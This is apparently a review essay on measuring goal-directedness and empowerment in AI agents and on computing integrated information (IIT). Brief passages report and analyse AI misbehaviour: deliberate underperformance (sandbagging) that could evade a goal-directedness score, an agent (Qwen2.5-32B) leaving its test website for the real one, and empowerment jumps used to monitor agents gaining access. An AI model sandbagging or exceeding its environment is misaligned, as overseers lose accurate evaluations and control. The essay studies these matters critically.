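Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that a goal-directed policy is one that would be best, or nearly best, for many possible rewards. They compare three ways of producing a policy for a Markov decision process. One is to pick an action for each state at random. Another is to attach a random reward to every transition between states and solve for a best policy. The last is to reward only some of the transitions and solve again, which should favour policies that look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

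G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

An exact value would require finding every reward function for which π is best. Xu and Rivera get around this with Bayes' theorem. They produce equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to guess the origin of each one. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from random rewards, then

G(π) = p / (1 − p)

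If random rewards produce a policy five times as often as random actions do, the classifier should give that policy p = 5/6, and so G = 5. The formula is exact for a perfect classifier but gives a proxy for a real one, because nobody has bounded the real classifier's error.

Xu and Rivera trained their classifiers on 10,000 random problems with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy got stuck in one state, followed by how many other states it could reach from those it visited. Policies that were best for some reward got stuck less often and could reach more states, consistent with earlier theoretical predictions about power-seeking.

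These problems are small enough to check the classifier's estimates of G by counting. Ten states with four actions allow 4^10 deterministic policies, so the denominator of the ratio is one in 1,048,576. One could estimate the numerator by solving a problem for many millions of random rewards and counting how often each policy is optimal. With five states and two actions there are only 32 policies, and a few thousand draws would be enough. Xu and Rivera report no such comparison. They judge the classifier by how well it sorts policies into the two groups, which is an easier test. A classifier that outputs 0.99 where the correct value is 0.999 sorts the policy correctly but estimates G as 99 instead of 999.

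The next test used a taxi game with 500 states, and the results were discouraging. Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the score stayed about the same. It also didn't change when they swapped every action for its counterpart, so that the taxi drove north wherever it used to drive south. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to something like how often a policy stays put, although they also doubt that the test used the right definition of coherence.

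The researchers had no list of states or best policies for LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. Instead, they fine-tuned (further trained) copies of it on school maths problems. Some copies learned from every token, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier then used each copy's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, to predict which kind of training the copy had received. It still worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the one-token and all-token ones.

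Xu and Rivera intended this as an analogue of sparse versus full rewards, but the analogy is weak. In a decision problem, a sparse reward sets a different goal from a full one, but a loss computed on one random token has the same average as the loss on all of them. The copies were therefore all learning the same thing, some from a noisier signal. By this stage the classifier measures how much of each text the training used. The comparison had also failed on the ten-state toy problems, where Xu and Rivera describe their classifiers and features, in an appendix, as "insufficient" for telling sparse-reward policies from full-reward ones.

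### What a model does with the abilities it has

A model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two explanations. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0])

where R_π is the model's score on a task, R_0 is the score from random choices, and R_c is the best score that any policy with the model's capabilities could get. E stands for the average. This is a different target from MEG. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time gets a GD of 1 if its sense of smell is too poor for it to do better, and less than 1 if it could have found the cheese more often.

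In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure blocks as often as it likes, but the readings have a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose the model can measure well enough to average 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or 65%.

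R_c is the hard part to compute because nobody can search through all the policies a model is capable of following. Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. They ask the model to measure a single block as accurately as it can, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers, each time adding errors of this kind to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest. In their other tasks, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment randomises a fifth of the model's actions and interrupts it with Wikipedia excerpts.

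The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with three to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. *GDM paper*, a comment on an online forum, puts their scores above 95% and GPT-4's above 70%. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went on to build. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which is taller than any block could be. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level that its measuring skill would have allowed.

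This score has no ground truth, even with three blocks, because R_c is itself an estimate. Everitt and colleagues instead compared it with two other signs of persistence: how high a model rebuilds a tower that keeps falling, and how many times it measures a single block. Both put the models in roughly the same order as the score did, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. This suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait, but not that the estimate of R_c is right.

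The estimate depends on the model performing as well as it can in the subtasks. If the model above were just as careless with only one block to measure, the simulation would predict towers of 16.5 cm, and the model's GD would rise to 100%. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks, and the drop in measurements supports this assumption for these eight models. But the *GDM paper* also suggests using the score to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), and a model that sandbagged equally on the whole task and its parts would still score 100%.

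*GDM paper* also objects that the method only works on tasks that split cleanly into subtasks, with a known way to calculate performance on the whole task from performance on the parts. Nobody knows how to do that calculation for fixing a bug in a large program or writing a good essay. Everitt and colleagues reply that goal-directedness seems to be a property of the model, so a score from suitable tasks should tell us something about other tasks. The models kept roughly the same order across the four main tasks, but all four involve stacking blocks, and their paper recommends testing hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. The best models also score so close to the maximum that this version of the test has little room to show whether newer ones are more goal-directed.

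### Looking inside an agent on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also try to distinguish inability from lack of goal-directedness, but by looking inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, a text map of a square grid and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. An ordinary search algorithm can find the best moves in such a grid, so the researchers could check every step.

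The model's share of best moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, but including a key with no door to open did. The model picked up this useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed the key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect it learned from texts about games that keys are worth having.

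They then trained probes, small networks that read information from a larger network's activations, to reconstruct the map. The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were less than two squares off on average. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time from activations just before it acted, compared with 25% by chance.

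The reconstructed maps can help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but some of the matches must be luck. In an open area, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so even a random move has about an even chance of being right on any given map. In full mazes, where usually only one move is right, the figure was 37%. The model's moves also fitted the maps slightly worse than they fitted the real grid (for example, 90% against 97% on the smallest grids), when they should have fitted the maps better if the maps showed what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reading off a single position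 for the agent and the goal when the model's representation is blurred. The fit did improve when they allowed several candidate positions, although extra candidates also give any move more chances to match. They could change the model's moves by editing its activations only when they edited all layers at once, so it isn't clear that the model uses the information that the probes read.

The study doesn't combine its results into one score, so it has no value to compare with an exact measure. Its setting would suit such a comparison very well, though. The MEG calculation ran on a laptop for 40 squares and should also work for the 225 squares of a 15 by 15 grid, and repeated runs of the model show how often it chooses each move. MEG depends only on the policy and its environment, so the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation. Researchers could therefore get a nearly exact value for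 a very large model, as long as its environment is tiny, and then check whether simpler scores, such as the share of best moves, rank models in the same order.

### Empowerment from recorded text

The substitute with the best evidence behind it is EELMA, an estimator that Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed for agents that read and write text. Its target is not quite the empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues defined, which is the most control that any way of choosing actions could give. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call that maximum potential empowerment. They distinguish it from effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual behaviour carries about the future. Song and colleagues estimate a version of the latter:

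E = average of log [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

Here s is the present state, a is the agent's action, and s* is the state after a random delay. The agent with one button to turn a lamp on and another to turn it off has a potential empowerment of 1 bit. If it presses both equally often, its effective empowerment is also 1 bit over a single step. If it always presses "on", its effective empowerment is zero, because an observer learns nothing from seeing which button it pressed. An agent that always makes the same excellent choice in each state also scores zero. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made the agents' choices vary, but the score therefore depends partly on the mix of goals.

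In a small game, one can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each action leads to each later state. Counting fails with text because the same state can have many descriptions. EELMA first turns each text into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then learns to pick out the true later observation from wrong ones taken from other runs, once given the agent's action and once without it. Each version scores how well a later observation fits, and the difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm in the formula.

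Each version gives a lower limit on some mutual information, but the difference between two lower limits can be too high or too low. Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for the true average. EELMA is therefore a proxy, although Song and colleagues show that the error would vanish with perfect training and an unlimited number of wrong observations to compare.

EELMA was checked against direct counting on a 5 by 5 grid with boxes, in three layouts, and on the four-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which has 81 possible arrangements. The two methods ranked the states of each game in similar order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When another language model paraphrased every observation, EELMA's typical error on the grid was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

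This check is useful but limited. Its "ground truth" was estimated from counts over 800 recorded runs, not calculated exactly. An agent and four numbered boxes can be arranged on a 5 by 5 grid in up to 6.4 million ways, so when the boxes can move, many of the counts are probably based on very few visits. The correlations also compare different states for the same agent, while EELMA is mainly used to compare different agents. An estimator that ranks states well could still rank agents badly.

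Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. No ground truth is available there, so they compared the estimates with the agents' success, giving more credit for quick solutions. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, but there was no clear relationship on the shopping site, and the rank correlation across all combinations of model and site was only 0.39. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 succeeded most often but had the lowest estimated empowerment. It completed 17% of the tasks and scored 0.39 bits, compared with 14% and 0.71 bits for GPT-4o, and 5% and 0.42 bits for GPT-4o-mini.

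Some agents also scored highly for the wrong reasons. Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, left the copy of Reddit in 41% of its runs and went to the real site and other pages. In a test of customer service for a shop, the smaller models invented invalid commands and got a different error message for each, which gave them higher scores than a larger model. An exact calculation might well have scored these agents highly too, because their actions did affect what they saw next. If so, these cases provide little evidence about EELMA's accuracy. They show that effective empowerment can be a poor guide to an agent's capability.

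The result most relevant to safety comes from a version of WebArena in which the agent had to find a username and password and log in by itself. Entering valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. A monitor might be able to use such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something, without a list of every kind of access.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026) proves that, in problems with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new reward if the distribution of possible rewards favours no particular direction. This guarantee fails for continuous states, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and still leave the agent almost unable to adapt. A correlation between empowerment and capability in small finite games may therefore not hold in larger worlds, even if researchers could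 compute empowerment perfectly.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate potential empowerment in much larger environments by training an agent to perform many distinguishable skills from a given state. In theory this can only underestimate the true value, because a better set of skills might exist. One of their environments is Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game with observations of 1,345 numbers each. Agents trained to seek high empowerment learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The researchers counted only an agent's effects on its inventory, because otherwise it could have scored points for controlling meaningless variables or for a skill that lowers its own health. Their agents are not language models, but a similar restriction might have prevented Qwen's visits to the real Reddit from counting.

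### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

If researchers have to decide which effects count, they may not be measuring a property of the agent at all. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Much of their case concerns how finely an observer describes a goal. When a mouse runs to some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or just an end to its hunger. All of these goals predict the same run. An experimenter could rule one out by offering the mouse a yellow sponge, but other descriptions would still fit after that and every further experiment, so the result depends on which goals the observer thought of testing.

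They also object that the models behind MEG contain only one agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The computation needed to work this out grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle to predicting how the two would adapt to each other. But an observer who only wants to score one mouse can treat the other's actual habits as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. The score is then valid as long as the other mouse keeps those habits.

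Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They use this result to criticize Xu and Rivera, but it is weak evidence against them, because Xu and Rivera's classifier reads activations from copies of a single model, not the raw weights of separate networks. The result also doesn't show that the two tasks left no trace, since running each small network on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned.

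The best reply to the argument about descriptions is that a relative quantity can still be informative. A car's speed differs for someone at the roadside and someone in another car, but people who measure it from the same point of view will agree. Likewise, two observers who agree on the variables, the utility function and the environment will get the same value for MEG, which measures how well that utility function predicts the agent's behaviour in that environment. *Active Inference* (2026) applies the same thinking to empowerment by separating the control that an agent could have from the control that it believes it has, both of which are well defined.

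Rajcic and Søgaard are open to such measures as useful heuristics, as long as researchers are clear about their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, though someone would still have to decide which behaviour to look for. There is therefore little to disagree about when a measure's variables are stated. The criticism is much more damaging for the LLaMA classifier, whose score isn't relative to any particular goal, outcome or environment.

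For each substitute, the table lists the largest system on which its developers compared it with its target, and the largest on which they used it.

| Substitute | Target | Largest system with ground truth | Largest system where applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Rivera: classifier of policies, later of activations | How much likelier a policy is under one way of sampling than another | None; the ten-state problems supplied the origin of each policy but no exact ratios | LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on maths problems |
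| Everitt and colleagues: task score relative to a simulation from subtasks | Share of its capabilities that a model uses towards a given goal | None | Eight models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to five blocks |
| Arghal and colleagues: share of best moves, and probes of activations | Goal-directedness, without a single formula | None for goal-directedness; best moves and true maps for grids up to 15 by 15 | GPT-OSS-20B on the same grids |
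| Song and colleagues: EELMA | Effective empowerment | Tower of Hanoi with 81 states and a 5 by 5 grid with boxes, using counts from recorded runs | GPT-4o, o3 and other models on the WebArena websites |

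## What is integrated information, and why can it be computed only for tiny systems?

Researchers have seldom compared substitutes for measures of agency with the exact values, but they have done so much more often for integrated information, which measures how far a system works as one whole.

The measure comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Its proponents start from features that they believe every experience has, such as being unified and specific. From these they derive a formula for Φ (phi), the degree of consciousness of any physical system. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) says that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within a system.

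Many researchers reject the theory. Critics object that it implies some consciousness almost everywhere, and Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates could have an arbitrarily high Φ. Barrett and colleagues reply that the experience of such a grid would be empty and unchanging, though they admit this is still counterintuitive. The measure can be useful whoever is right. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, points out that the mathematics still holds if one replaces "consciousness" with "irreducibility" throughout.

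### The whole minus its parts

The present state of a system usually gives some information about its next state. Integrated information is, roughly, the amount that would be lost if each part had to be predicted from its own present state alone. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, lists many formulas for this. The simplest, from Adam Barrett and Anil Seth, applies to a system X that a cut divides into parts A and B:

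φ = I(X₀; X₁) − I(A₀; A₁) − I(B₀; B₁)

I is mutual information, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the present and the next state.

Suppose a system has two binary units that copy each other, and all four of its states are equally likely at the start. The state of the whole system determines its next state, so the whole carries 2 bits of information about what comes next. Each unit alone carries 0 bits about its own next state, because that depends only on the other unit. So φ = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits. If each unit copies itself instead, the whole still carries 2 bits, but each unit now carries 1 bit about its own next state. Then φ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be for two units that don't interact.

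A larger system can be cut in several places. Suppose a system has four units, where A and B copy each other, and so do C and D. A cut that separates A and C from B and D breaks every connection and loses all 4 bits, while a cut between the two pairs loses nothing. The system's integrated information is the smallest loss over all cuts, which is zero here because the two pairs are independent. Researchers call the cut with the smallest loss the minimum information partition, and Tegmark calls it the "cruelest cut". Most versions of the measure adjust for the size of the parts when choosing this cut, because cutting off a single unit often loses little information even if the system divides more naturally elsewhere.

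The simple formula can be negative if the starting states are not equally likely. Suppose the two units that copy themselves always start in the same state as each other. The whole then carries only 1 bit, and each part carries that same bit, so the formula subtracts it twice and gives φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Griffith's more basic objection is that two units that copy each other never combine information, because each has only one input. If two halves of a brain did nothing but copy their states back and forth, he would not expect them to share one experience. He prefers to count synergy, the information that several sources give only jointly, like the two switches of the stairwell lamp. The copying pair has none. If each unit instead behaves like the lamp, turning on when exactly one of the two units was on, the simple formula and the synergy both give 1 bit. Griffith's test is therefore whether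 separate sources could account for the information, whereas IIT's is whether separate places could.

### What version 3.0 adds

The simple formula gives one number for a system's average behaviour. In version 3.0 of the theory (Oizumi and colleagues), Φ instead describes a system in one particular state, and the calculation also covers the groups of units within the system. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard software for this calculation. The software takes a transition probability matrix as input.

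The first step is to choose a candidate system, which can be any subset of the units, and hold all other units in their present state. The next is to choose a group of units within the candidate, which the theory calls a mechanism, and work out what its present state implies about the past or future state of a group called its purview, which may be the same group. "Mechanism" here does not mean the rule by which a system changes state.

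One of Mayner and colleagues' examples has three logic gates, A, B and C. Gate A turns on if B or C was on. If A is on now, B and C cannot both have been off a moment ago, which rules out two of the eight possible past states and leaves the other six equally likely. The calculation starts by treating all eight states as equally likely, as if an experimenter had set the system to each of them equally often, because it is meant to measure what the units cause rather than what they usually do.

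The software then cuts the connections between parts of the group and its purview, and measures how much the probabilities change. Version 3.0 uses the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. The smallest change across all possible cuts is the φ of that group and purview. For each group, the software finds the highest φ of any past purview and the highest φ of any future purview, and gives the group the lower of the two. In the example, six of the seven possible groups have a φ above zero.

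These steps yield only a list of groups, with their purviews and values. To get Φ, the software divides the candidate system in two, replaces the signals from one side to the other with noise, and builds the whole list again. Φ measures how much the list changes under the division that changes it least. The last step is to repeat the whole procedure for every other candidate system and choose the one with the highest Φ. According to the theory, only that system is conscious. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, count six nested searches for a minimum or maximum in this procedure.

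### Two quantities in version 4.0

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2023) splits integrated information into two measures. System integrated information, φ_s, is used to select among candidate systems, and structure integrated information, Φ, measures how much integrated information the selected system contains.

To calculate φ_s, one first finds the next state that the present state does most to bring about. If that state has probability p in the intact system and p′ after a cut, the loss on the effect side is

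φ_e = p · log₂ (p / p′)

A similar formula applies to the past, and the loss is the lower of the two values. The minimum information partition is the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could have cut. For the two units that copy each other, p is 1. Cutting both connections makes all four possible next states equally likely, so p′ is 1/4 and the loss is 2 bits.

Φ, by contrast, is the sum of the φ values of all the irreducible groups in the winning system, plus a further value for each relation, which is a set of groups whose purviews overlap. The number of relations can be enormous, so a system with a modest φ_s can have a huge Φ. A result about one quantity is therefore weak evidence about the other, and anyone proposing a substitute for "integrated information" needs to specify which one it stands in for.

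A 2025 refinement changed the definition again. It caps φ_s at −log₂ p, a measure of how uncertain the next state was, where p is that state's probability. In a deterministic system p is 1, so φ_s is zero however the units are connected. By Griffith's calculations, the cause-side value for the copying pair was 2 bits in the 2008, 2014 and 2023 versions and is zero in the 2025 version. He doesn't see why a theory of consciousness should exclude deterministic systems. These changes also mean that a substitute may closely match one version of the measure but not the next.

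### The cost of the calculation

The searches are nested, so their sizes multiply. A candidate system of ten units contains 1,023 groups, each with 1,023 possible purviews in the past and as many in the future. That makes about two million combinations, each with its own partitions to check. Version 3.0 requires a new list for each of the system's 1,022 one-way cuts, which brings the total to over two billion combinations before the software examines any smaller candidate.

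Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, report that the computation required for n binary units is proportional to n × 53^n. Going from six units to seven multiplies the work by 53 × 7/6, or about 62. If six units took one second, seven would take about a minute, eight about an hour, ten about five months, and twelve about 1,400 years. Nilsen and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten to twelve units, unless researchers make special assumptions about the system. A computer a thousand times faster would raise that limit by fewer than two units, though the software can skip some of the work if many connections are missing.

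In version 4.0 the cuts are more varied, because a system can be divided into any number of parts and each part can lose its inputs, its outputs or both. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) counts 3 distinct cuts for two units, 1,061 for five and 510,313 for eight. By comparison, eight units can be divided into two parts in only 127 ways.

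These figures are for known procedures, and nobody has shown that the calculation must take 53^n steps. Reading the transition probability matrix takes only about 2^n steps, so a much faster method might exist. Such a method is known for some very regular systems.

### Does the target exist for real systems?

Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to calculate integrated information for a brain. Barrett and colleagues argue that the formula does not give a well-defined value for processes with memory or for unbounded continuous quantities. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) shows that the choice of grain makes both problems harder to avoid.

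The grain is the level of detail in a description of a system. It sets what counts as a unit, how long a time step lasts, and which states a unit can be in. One could describe a brain by its regions, its neurons or the molecules in them, and define a neuron's state as on or off, or as its number of spikes per tenth of a second. IIT's proponents want Φ to be a property of the system itself, not of a description, so the theory requires the grain that gives the highest Φ. Nobody knows how to search all possible grains. If even one grain produces a process with memory, the formula has no value for that grain, so the maximum over all grains is undefined.

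Barrett and Mediano's example is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step with equal chance. A light is on whenever the number is above some threshold. If the light is on now, it is certain to be on after the next step if the number is two or more above the threshold, but the chance is only one half if the number is one above. Calculating the overall chance that the light stays on therefore requires a probability for each value the number could have. Under the theory, all values must be equally likely, which is impossible because there are infinitely many. Including more of the past doesn't help either, because the range of possible values keeps growing.

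They also object that version 3.0 needs a distance between states. For binary units, this distance is the number of units that differ, but units with more than two states have no standard distance. For example, the distance from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is 3 if one adds the changes, 2.24 in a straight line, or 2 if only the largest change counts. The choice can change Φ. This objection is weaker against φ_s in version 4.0, because its formula compares probabilities and contains no distance between states.

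Version 3.0 can fail to give a unique value of Φ even for a toy system. Two purviews often tie for the highest φ, and the choice between them affects the rest of the calculation. Hanson and Walker followed every way of resolving the ties for a system of one AND gate and one OR gate and found 83 valid values of Φ, including zero. A three-unit model of the yeast cell cycle had 244 valid values, from 0 to 0.83, although the published value was 0.09. Of the ten published systems they list, only a pair of copying units had a single value. Researchers need a fixed rule for breaking ties before they can treat such a value as ground truth.

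### Replies from the theory's defenders

*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2020) argues that most of these problems come from the particular formulas of version 3.0, not from the idea behind the theory. It separates the general procedure from the tools it uses, so that the tools can be replaced.

For processes with memory, they replace the one-step transition rule with the system's whole trajectory. They set a group of units to its present state, average over all states of the other units, and follow the resulting trajectory. Continuous time has no "next step", so they suggest looking at the distant future and the distant past. This seems a poor choice for many systems, because a noisy system whose state eventually stops depending on where it started would have no integrated information, and a system that oscillates forever never settles on a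 value. They also mention using a fixed time interval, which avoids both problems, but the choice of interval is arbitrary.

Kleiner and Tull have a better answer for continuous quantities. If a quantity has no fixed limits, they suggest averaging over a large region around the present state, weighting the possibilities by ordinary length or volume. But the result could depend on the size of the region. They also propose choosing a distance between states that matches how similar the corresponding experiences are, which they think is feasible for colours. This would help only someone who accepts the theory as an account of experience. A researcher who wants to measure how integrated a piece of software is has no experiences to compare.

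Barrett and colleagues reply that trajectories don't remove the problem of memory. Averaging over the units outside a group requires assigning probabilities to their present states, and in a process with memory this still leaves their past unspecified. The two sides seem to mean different things by a state. Kleiner and Tull assume, as physicists usually do, that a full description of the present determines what happens next. Under that assumption, a light that repeats on, on, off, off has four states rather than two, and no memory. Barrett and colleagues could accept this, but the theory also requires the coarser description in which the light is just on or off, and under that description the process has memory again. Kleiner and Tull do not consider their new definitions satisfactory as a general version of the theory.

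A more modest response is to give up the claim that Φ belongs to the system alone. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) returns to the 2008 approach because later versions depart from standard information theory and work only for small discrete systems. Other researchers use the states a system actually visits instead of treating all states as equally likely, which allows continuous quantities and some kinds of memory. Someone studying a network of logic gates can also declare the gates to be the units and the clock tick to be the time step. Φ is then defined, but its value depends on that description, much as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends on the variables an observer chooses.

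### Exact results for rings of any size

Two papers from October 2026 avoid the limit of a dozen units by proving results about whole families of systems. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies binary units arranged in a circle. Each unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours.

Mayeux proves that for every ring of eight or more units whose size is not a multiple of three, the whole ring has a φ_s above 4 in every state, while every smaller subset of its units stays below 4, so the whole ring has the highest φ_s. The proof requires the rule to be reversible, meaning that each state has exactly one possible predecessor, and the rule is not reversible when the number of units is a multiple of three.

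He also proves a lower bound on Φ for a ring of N units that are all on:

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

The brackets mean rounding down. The bound is negative, and so useless, for eleven units or fewer. It is about 27 million for twenty units and 1.8 × 10^46 for forty. The bound grows fast because every stretch of three or more neighbouring units is an irreducible group. At least N²/8 such stretches contain any given unit, and every set of two or more of these stretches counts as a relation.

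The proof assistant Lean checked both theorems, and AI assistants wrote most of the formal proofs. Mayeux had expected Φ to grow even faster, but these rings turned out to have too few irreducible groups. He warns that exact calculations could not have settled how fast Φ grows, because systems whose Φ grows at very different rates can look nearly the same at a dozen units. This is a concern for any substitute tested only on systems that small.

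The results depend on the version of the theory. Mayeux uses the 2023 definitions. Under the 2025 refinement, his rings would have a φ_s of zero because they are deterministic, so their φ_s would no longer exceed that of any competing system.

Tanabe uses the refined definition and adds noise. In his rings each unit copies the one before it and gets it right with probability η, which is between 1/2 and 1. If all n units are in the same state, then

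φ_s = min { 2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η }

The first term is the loss from the minimum information partition. The intact ring stays in its present state with probability ηⁿ, and each severed connection replaces one factor of η with 1/2. Tanabe proves that the minimum information partition severs two connections in a ring of any size. The second term is the limit that the refinement imposes. For two units that copy each other correctly 75% of the time, the formula gives 0.66. The maximum for two units is 0.75, at a reliability of 77%, and the maximum for ten units is 0.94, at a reliability of 94%. The maximum approaches 1 as rings get larger. The standard software gave the same values as the formula for rings of up to five units, and a separate check of every cut confirmed the result about two severed connections for rings of up to eight units.

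Tanabe also compares rings with networks made of separate loops. With three units at 75% reliability, a single ring has a φ_s of 0.49. If two of the units copy each other and the third copies itself, the φ_s of the whole is zero. When all the units are on, both networks give exactly the same probabilities for every next state. A substitute that relies only on those probabilities could not distinguish the two networks, even with perfect data. Distinguishing them would require information about what happens from other states, or about how the units are connected.

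The formula also gives the correct φ_s for rings too large ever to calculate directly. A ring of 1,000 units with a reliability of about 99.93% has a φ_s of about 0.999, and a researcher could test a substitute for φ_s against this number. But the formula is so short because the ring's units and connections are all alike, so a substitute could pass this test and still fail on a network with irregular wiring.

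## How well do the substitutes track integrated information where it can be computed?

The main evidence comes from Nilsen and colleagues, who compared two kinds of substitute with the exact Φ of integrated information theory 3.0 on about two thousand tiny networks. Shortcuts within the exact calculation were almost perfectly accurate but still very slow. Measures that take less than a second were much less accurate, and part of their apparent success came from networks that were easy to classify.

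### The test networks

Nilsen and colleagues generated 2,032 random networks, each with three to six binary units. A unit turns on if more of its active inputs excite it than inhibit it. They varied how many connections each network had and how many of those were inhibitory, and they discarded duplicates that differed only in how their units were labeled. The networks are deterministic, meaning that a given state always leads to the same next state. The test covered 61,224 states in total.

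Some of the substitutes need a recording of the network's activity instead of its transition probability matrix. The researchers produced one by starting each network in every possible state in turn, letting it run, and joining the runs end to end. Without the restarts, the recording would include only a few of the network's states, because a network without randomness soon settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Few real recordings are this complete, so the test favored the substitutes that rely on recordings.

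Nao Tsuchiya, a neuroscientist who helped develop one of the substitutes, reviewed the paper before publication. He found that the draft's equations for the length of the recordings could not be right, and Nilsen and colleagues corrected them. In the final version, every recording contains about 25,000 ones and zeros, whatever the network's size. Tsuchiya also noticed that some results covered only 1,981 networks. A computer crash had corrupted the data for the other 51 networks, which all had six units, and the researchers did not think replacing the data would make a noticeable difference.

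### Accurate but slow

One shortcut, called cut-one, is to test only the cuts that separate a single unit from all the others, which reduces the number of one-way cuts of a six-unit system from 62 to 12. The shortcut may miss the cut with the smallest loss, so the result can be too high but never too low. On average it was 2% to 4% too high.

Another shortcut, "no new concepts", saves work after each cut. The exact calculation rebuilds the whole list of irreducible groups, because a cut can create new ones. The shortcut assumes that this doesn't happen and checks only the groups already on the list. Both shortcuts had a linear correlation above 0.996 with the exact Φ.

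A third shortcut assumes that the whole network is the candidate system with the highest Φ, instead of searching for that system. It can underestimate Φ but not overestimate it, since a smaller group of units might have a higher value. Its estimates for individual states had a correlation of 0.94 with Φ. The correlation rose to 0.96 when Nilsen and colleagues first removed units that could not belong to the system with the highest Φ, such as those with no inputs or no outputs.

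All of these shortcuts have been called approximations, but by the criterion of Barrett and colleagues they are proxies, because nobody has proved how large their error can be.

The shortcuts also save too little time to make larger networks practical. For densely connected networks of six units, the exact calculation took an average of 2.6 hours and cut-one took 15 minutes, which was 33 times as long as cut-one took for five units. If it kept slowing down at that rate, it would need about eight hours for seven units and eleven days for eight. Cut-one reduces the number of ways to cut the system, but not the number of partitions to check for each group and purview. Nilsen and colleagues suggest applying a similar shortcut to those partitions, which could save much more time.

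### Fast but less accurate

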